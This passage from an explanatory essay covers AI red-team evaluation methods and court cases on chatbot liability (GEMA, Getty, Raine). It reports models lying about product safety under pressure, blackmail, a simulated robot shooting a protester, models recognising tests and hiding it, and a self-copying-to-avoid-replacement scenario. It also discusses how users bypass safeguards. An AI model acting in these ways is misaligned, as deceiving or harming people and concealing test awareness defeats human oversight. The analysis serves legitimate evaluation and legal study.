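| Nothing matters except getting it out | 80% | 80% | 1% |

A red team that tried only the last message would report 80 percent for both models, and a reader would conclude that they were equally dishonest. To estimate what would happen at the company, the evaluator multiplies each rate by the share of deliveries in its row and adds up the results:

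**Model A: 0.90 × 2% + 0.07 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% + 0.01 × 80% ≈ 3.6%**

**Model B: 0.90 × 40% + 0.07 × 52% + 0.02 × 65% + 0.01 × 80% ≈ 42%**

Model B would mislabel nearly twelve times as many bad batches. Someone can talk Model A into lying, which the company could partly fix by stopping managers from sending such messages. That wouldn't help much with Model B, which lies without being persuaded to.

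The top row matters most for this forecast, but a small test is least reliable there. If the true rate is 2 percent, a test of 30 runs would show no false labels about 55 percent of the time. With 300 runs, that would happen in only about 1 in 400 tests. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore probably run the dull version of the scene more often than the dramatic one.

She shouldn't read much into the exact shape of the curve. The messages have an order but no natural spacing, so a sudden jump between two of them may only mean that she left out a message in between. Writing several versions of each message would show how much of the difference comes from incidental wording.

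Changing one element of a prompt at a time can miss the elements' combined effect, as with the two overlapping hints about honey. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the threat alone had almost no effect and the instruction alone lowered the score by 9.3 points, but together they lowered it by 30.2. Someone who tested only threats would have concluded that they were harmless. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding the threat to the instruction made the drop smaller, so more pressure doesn't always lower the score further.

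Rare behaviour causes trouble for the graders as well. The author of the always-answer study had a language model and a keyword search look for scheming in the same responses. They agreed on 91 to 100 percent of them, which sounds excellent. But suppose two graders each flag 3 responses out of 100 and never the same ones. They agree on the other 94, though they haven't agreed on a single case of the thing they were looking for. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

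**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

These graders would agree about 94.2 percent of the time by chance (0.97² + 0.03²), so kappa is (0.940 − 0.942) ÷ 0.058, or roughly −0.03. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. In the study, kappa ranged from −0.003 to 0.074, so the study's count of scheming depends heavily on which grader one believes.

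### When the model suspects a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, makes this doubtful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the findings, says that in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

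A model can consider whether it is being tested and still get the answer wrong. If Mythos 5.2 also raised the question in 96 percent of real sessions, raising it wouldn't help the model tell tests from deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both how readily models distinguish the two and how well they can do it. Good behaviour in tests is most misleading when a model makes the distinction both readily and well.

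Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing evaluation awareness increases covert harmful behaviour, as it did with Sonnet 4.5's blackmail, and that adding it reduces such behaviour. An anonymous social media post reproduced in RT en Español's *¿Qué podría salir mal?* (2026) claims that in the delivery robot scenario, GPT-5.6 shot in only 1 of 30 runs after being told that the scene was a simulation. The post gives no source, so this is weak evidence, but anyone with the test's code could check it in an afternoon.

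The worst possibility for a plot of behaviour against pressure is that the pressure itself reveals the test to the model. A manager's message that mentions a truck is believable, but one saying that nothing else in the world matters sounds as if a researcher wrote it. The measured rate might then level off or fall at the top of the scale because the model has stopped believing the scene, and a reader would mistake this for resistance to pressure. This may partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with a survival threat than with a dull message about an audit, though the study's author suggests instead that the threat triggers some resistance to the instruction.

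An evaluator can look for this by recording how often the model voices suspicion at each level of pressure. If that share rises from 10 to 90 percent as the pressure increases, she should trust her low-pressure results more than her high-pressure ones. But voiced suspicion is an imperfect measure. In the steel-plant test, mostly Claude 4.5 models voiced it, and how often they did so changed with the label for the reasoning and the format of the tools, which are unrelated to the scenario. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Mythos has behaved as if it knew it was being tested, with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

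### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety benchmarks present a model with short scenarios and a few possible answers. A test in this style could describe the warehouse, the protester and the camera feed in a paragraph and ask the model whether it would shoot, which would take much less work than building the scene. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to predict what an agent built on the same model does.

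They compare the problem to personality tests. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it are outgoing. Similarly, an AI benchmark is useful only if the model's answers predict how it behaves once it has tools, memory and software that turns its text into actions. That behaviour must also hold across the many situations in which people use the model. If the benchmark asks the model what it would do, the model must also be able to predict its own behaviour and be inclined to report the prediction honestly.

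Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model learns from one paragraph that it will be replaced and could secretly copy itself, and it has to answer whether it would. A real agent would get a stream of lunch plans, office gossip, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. It would have to work out that the upgrade meant its replacement and that copying was possible, and nobody would ask whether it would copy itself. The questionnaire gives the model most of what it would otherwise have to work out, as the pasted lemonade recipe did.

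The argument is strongest against reassuring answers. Almost any modern chatbot will write that it wouldn't shoot a protester over a parcel, because its training rewarded that kind of reply. The answers may still help compare models, since models that give worse answers might also act worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question an open empirical one.

The delivery test is closer to an agent's work than a questionnaire is, because the models had to act on what the camera showed them, though a simulated warehouse is still much simpler than a real street. Someone could easily check the argument by describing the blocked entrance in words to the same five models, 30 times each, and asking what they would do. If GPT-5.6 said every time that it would wait, its answers would not have predicted the 21 runs in which it fired.

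## GEMA, Getty and who answers for an output

If a real delivery robot shot a protester, a court would have to decide how to divide the blame among the company that trained the model, the company that put a gun on the robot, and the customer who ordered the delivery. It couldn't decide this just from knowing that the model can shoot people, or even that it did so in 21 of 30 runs.

Chatbots raise the same problem with words. Suppose a chatbot learned the lemonade company's secret recipe in training. If a customer asks how the company makes its lemonade and gets the recipe, the developer seems responsible for the leak. If an employee pastes in the recipe, asks for a neater version and posts it online, the employee leaked it. The chatbot wrote out the recipe in both cases. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart on disputes like this.

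### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" ("Men") and a children's song about Christmas baking. According to the Munich regional court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), nobody disputed that OpenAI had used the lyrics as training data.

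GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT plain questions in German, such as what the lyrics of a song were, who wrote them and how the chorus went. Then they asked for the first and second verses. The chatbot didn't search the web. Some tests used GPT-4, and others used custom versions of GPT-4o, which any paying customer can set up. The custom versions had standing instructions that described the chatbot as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full.

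ChatGPT reproduced large parts of five songs. For the other four, it gave a correct passage, such as a chorus, and made up other verses.

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers by trying its prompts several times and by telling the chatbot it was an expert. It also argued that the user alone makes any copy, because the prompt starts the process and largely determines the content.

### The thirteen-question riddle

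To show how a user can provoke lyrics, OpenAI submitted a riddle with 13 questions, each with a one-word answer. Among other things, OpenAI asked for another word for "without breath", the product of six times six, and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper when it won the 2014 World Cup. Strung together, the answers produced lines from two of the songs. The judges agreed that users can provoke outputs, but thought the riddle helped GEMA's case because GEMA had asked only a few simple questions, which were very different from the riddle.

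That seems right, and a control would show why. A chatbot that had never seen the songs could still solve the riddle, because the clues determine the words, but it would have to make up the lyrics of "Männer" if someone asked for them. The riddle supplies its own answer, as the pasted lemonade recipe did, only less obviously.

The instruction to be an expert is harder to judge, but it contains no lyrics. It may make the chatbot more likely to answer, and perhaps more likely to make up verses it hasn't memorised. That affects how often ordinary customers would get lyrics, but not whether the model had memorised them.

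The song titles supplied a little of the text. The correct passage from "Männer" is 15 words long, and four of those words are "Männer" itself, which GEMA's lawyers had typed. Even with a one in ten chance per word, guessing the other 11 would take about 100 billion tries. The judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, but that reason is weaker for these 15 words than for the five songs that ChatGPT gave at length.

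### Control over the copying

The Munich judges treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model. OpenAI had objected that nobody could identify data in the model that represented a particular song. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which lacks much of the original recording but still counts as a copy.

The court, LG München I, then had to decide who made the further copies that appeared on users' screens. Under German law, that depends on who had control over the act. The court held that the OpenAI companies did, because they ran the models, were responsible for the models' design and had trained them on the lyrics. In its view, a user who types a simple prompt only triggers the copying. The court distinguished this from online radio recorders, where the user is considered to make the copy. It concluded in its press release that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible"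 (English text in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*).

But the judges accepted that a developer might lose control of an output to a user who provokes it, which could change the result. They didn't have to decide how much provoking that would take.

OpenAI also wanted the court to assess each answer separately instead of the whole chat, much as it later graded its 325 responses to the GAO's investigators one by one. In one chat, ChatGPT gave a correct chorus and then, in reply to the next prompt, an invented verse. The judges treated the two answers as one output and held that the invented verse didn't make the chorus any less recognisable.

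The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages. It rejected GEMA's claim that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, so the ruling isn't final.

### Watermarks in London

Getty Images, a stock photo agency, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some of Stable Diffusion's pictures contained distorted versions of the watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock put on their photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice decided the case, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, on November 4, 2025.

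SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025) reports that Getty had by then dropped its copyright claim about training because it lacked a link to the UK, and its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. Getty still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy, but it lost on this point because the model didn't contain a copy of any of the works, according to Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability*.

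On the remaining trade mark claims, Stability accepted that Stable Diffusion could produce watermarks, but called Getty's prompts contrived and argued that Getty had to prove that watermarked images appeared "in the wild". Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty won only on older versions of the model because it had no evidence that any real user in the UK had generated a watermarked image with later versions. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025) reports that even on the older versions, the judge found only a handful of infringing images, and just one of them infringed Getty's own watermark rather than iStock's.

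Getty also claimed that the watermarks harmed its reputation or gave Stability an unfair advantage. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), this claim failed because Getty didn't prove that there was any economic harm, that users looked for watermarked images, or that the watermarks changed how consumers behaved.

Hardly anyone wants a stock agency's name across a picture, so a watermark that appears in response to an ordinary request is a fairly good sign of the developer's contribution. If a user asks for a footballer celebrating a goal and gets a watermark as well, the watermark must have come from the training data. A tester who asks for a footballer "with a Getty Images watermark" has supplied the idea herself, although the model still had to learn what the watermark looks like.

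Kangxin reports that Smith judged infringement as of the date Stability released each model, not the date somebody generated an image. This prevents a developer from escaping liability for an old version by fixing the next one.

### How much the wording mattered

| | Munich | London |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed output | Song lyrics | Watermarks |
| Law applied to the output | Copyright | Trade marks |
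| View of the claimant's prompts | Simple, so they proved memorisation | Not enough for later versions |
| Did the claimant need evidence of ordinary use? | No | Yes, for later versions |
| Did the model contain copies? | Yes | No |

Much of the difference comes from the law. Under the EU rule that the Munich judges applied, a company makes a work available if the public can retrieve it, whether or not anyone does. Trade mark law depends on how the public sees a mark, so a watermark that only Getty's lawyers have seen can hardly mislead a customer. GEMA therefore needed to prove something close to a capability, while Getty needed evidence of what real users had received. Evidence like the 20 million chats from the New York Times case would have helped Getty.

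Neither the GEMA court nor the Getty court fully excused the developer on the ground that users type the prompts. GEMA won on most of its claims, and in Getty, Smith found Stability liable for some images.

The Munich judges used the simplicity of the prompts both to prove that the model had memorised the lyrics and to decide who was responsible. Proving memorisation doesn't require a simple prompt. Ahmed and colleagues proved that Claude had memorised *Harry Potter*, even though they had to bypass its safeguards first. Simplicity is more relevant to responsibility, since a developer should expect simple questions. But the ruling doesn't settle who is responsible when a user does most of the work, spending an hour defeating refusals, and the lyrics come entirely from the developer's model.

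In a Hungarian case, the publisher Like Company asked Google's Gemini to summarise an article on a named website about a singer's plan to introduce dolphins into a lake. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) reports that the chatbot accurately summarised the article's main points. The prompt identified the article and its subject, but the other details in the summary must have come from elsewhere. The Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice, among other things, whether the chatbot's provider is responsible for reproducing an article when the user's instruction matches or refers to it.

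According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, an Advocate General, who advises that court, concluded on November 3, 2026 that a chatbot that retrieves and reuses press articles in real time may infringe publishers' rights. The judges have not yet ruled.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In copyright cases, the person harmed is usually not the person who typed the prompt, but Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, was both. He died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming, among other things, that ChatGPT's design was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger, and that the company was negligent (MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the claims).

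Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and later began to confide in it. His parents call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they allege OpenAI's monitoring system flagged Adam mentioning suicide more than 200 times, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They also contend that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but didn't block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

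OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing. In a passage quoted by Futurism, it attributed the harm, to the extent anything had caused it, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It said he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT while under age. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to support more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its warnings.

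Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing". PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that he was amazed OpenAI would accuse Adam of breaking its terms. He and the family also accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

Both sides' numbers can be true, and we can't conclude much from them. A message that refers someone to a crisis line may well mention suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions may be the same referrals OpenAI cites in its defence. Chatbots also tend to write much more than their users. It would be more useful to know who raised each subject first and what ChatGPT wrote after each referral. In Syed's case, the English judges had a log of the chats. OpenAI says the family quoted Adam's chats selectively, and it has given the court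 full transcripts under seal, so the judge can check the quotes against them but the public can't.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', to proceed together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a central dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families are also suing for negligence, so they would probably still have a case even if OpenAI wins that argument.

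### Foreseeable use

American product liability law generally requires manufacturers to plan for misuse they can foresee. People stand on chairs, so a company whose chairs collapse under a standing adult can't avoid liability by printing "for sitting only" on the seat.

This makes it awkward for OpenAI to rely on its terms. Its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, which suggests that the company foresaw such use. The 100 referrals also show that OpenAI had prepared for such conversations. And because ChatGPT helps with homework, the company should have expected teenage users.

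OpenAI has a better argument if foreseeability means predicting what a particular person will do. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will certainly discuss suicide or violence with it, but it is much harder to predict which of them will act. Adam's case is harder for OpenAI than that of a user who asks one ambiguous question, because there is a long record of his conversations.

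But foreseeing a danger doesn't make a company liable for every resulting injury. Carmakers, for example, know that people will crash. For the negligence claims, the court will have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and the referrals are evidence that it did.

### Control and content

OpenAI chooses ChatGPT's training data, decides what it refuses, and can change either. If the Raines are right that ChatGPT blocked copyrighted material more firmly than conversations about self-harm, then firmer safeguards for self-harm were technically possible. They might not have worked as well, because copied text is easier to recognise than a person in danger.

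A developer has less control over a model that anyone can download. If a user retrains the model to remove its refusals, much of the Munich judges' argument no longer applies to the modified model, although the original developer still decided to release it. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model also has some control. In the delivery test, whoever gave the robot a gun made a decision that no model developer could easily undo.

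Who chose the content also matters. The riddle's author chose all 13 words, while someone who asks for a song's lyrics chooses only the song. Users typically choose even less when the output is a false statement, because someone who asks an honest question hasn't chosen to get a wrong answer. In 2026, a Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as Google's own words and held the company liable for false ones, according to London Freelance's *Google is liable as publisher of ‘AI’ output*.

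### Getting around a safeguard

OpenAI's strongest argument in Raine is that Adam worked around its safeguards. Lawyers would ask whether his conduct broke the chain of causation between the company's design and the harm. The answer may depend on how hard the safeguards were to get around, since people are more likely to blame a safe's manufacturer if the door opens when somebody leans on it than if a burglar has to drill all night.

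Suppose a chatbot refuses to reveal the lemonade recipe until the user says he is writing a novel about lemonade. If one person thinks of this excuse, the developer can reasonably say that he tricked the chatbot. But if the developer can see from its records that a thousand people a day use it, the excuse has become an ordinary way of using the chatbot that the developer should expect. The effort involved matters less than whether the developer knew, or should have known, that the method worked.

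The purpose of the safeguard matters too. A filter on bomb-making instructions protects the public from the user, so it seems fair to blame a user who defeats it. Safeguards against self-harm protect the user from himself, like a childproof cap on a medicine bottle, and nobody would accuse a child who got the cap off of misusing the bottle. This weakens OpenAI's defence considerably but doesn't defeat it, because a 16-year-old isn't a toddler and even a good cap doesn't stop every child. The defence would be reasonable if the company's safeguards were about as good as anyone could have made them at the time, and settling that takes evidence about GPT-4o, not about Adam.

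### Why entrapment doesn't transfer

OpenAI's complaint that GEMA provoked ChatGPT differs from an entrapment defence, even though the party bringing the case had arranged the offence. OpenAI was asking a court to excuse a company because of what its user typed, whereas entrapment excuses a defendant whom the state induced to commit a crime. The worry about officials manufacturing crimes doesn't arise here, because GEMA's lawyers are not state officials.

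A test purchase is a closer comparison. A handbag company that suspects a shop of selling fakes can send someone to buy one, just as plain-clothes officers in Lord Nicholls's example could buy cans of lager. The shop can't complain that the buyer asked for the bag, but it could if he had brought the bag with him, which is roughly what happens with the lyrics in OpenAI's riddle.

Unlike the defendant in an entrapment case, a company sued over its chatbot wasn't itself pressured, because the prompts were aimed at the model. Proving that the model complied only after forty refusals therefore doesn't show whether the company was careless, which depends on what its staff knew and what they could have fixed.

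In the suicide cases, the comparison with entrapment is partly reversed, because the families accuse the chatbot of leading the user on. The San Francisco Focal reports that Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced existential ideas unprompted. If so, the chatbot's role was closer to the government agent's, and a court would want to know what Mathias was thinking before those conversations, much as the Supreme Court wanted to know about Jacobson before the letters. But even if Mathias was already unhappy, that wouldn't excuse the company in the way that predisposition helps a prosecutor, because an unhappy boy needs more protection from a chatbot.

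### When a tester's prompts are fair evidence

Suppose the lemonade company sues a chatbot's developer over its recipe. What the company's tester has to prove depends on what the company claims.

If a red-teamer claims that the model contains the recipe, she can use almost any prompt that doesn't supply the answer, however strange. The developer's objection that no customer would write such a prompt is irrelevant to that claim.

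That objection is good if the company claims customers are getting the recipe. The tester then needs records of real chats, or at least ordinary questions she wrote before she knew which would work. She also has to give the judge the prompts that failed, for the same reason readers of the blackmail study needed to know about its earlier drafts.

If the company claims that the developer was careless, the age of the bypass matters most. A bypass she invented the night before the hearing is weak evidence of what the developer should have done last year, but one she reported in March that still worked in June is much stronger evidence. GEMA had sent OpenAI a warning letter a year before the judgment, and LG München I found that the OpenAI companies had known since at least 2021 that their models could memorise training data.

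The developer needs her full transcripts too, as the companies did after the GAO's tests. But once it has them, it can block those exact prompts, as Stability did, and the judge may then see a chatbot that refuses everything she claims it answered. Before handing anything over, she should record all her runs, including the failures, and hold back some reworded versions of each prompt for an independent expert to try. If the developer has blocked only the wording it saw, the reworded prompts will probably still produce the recipe.
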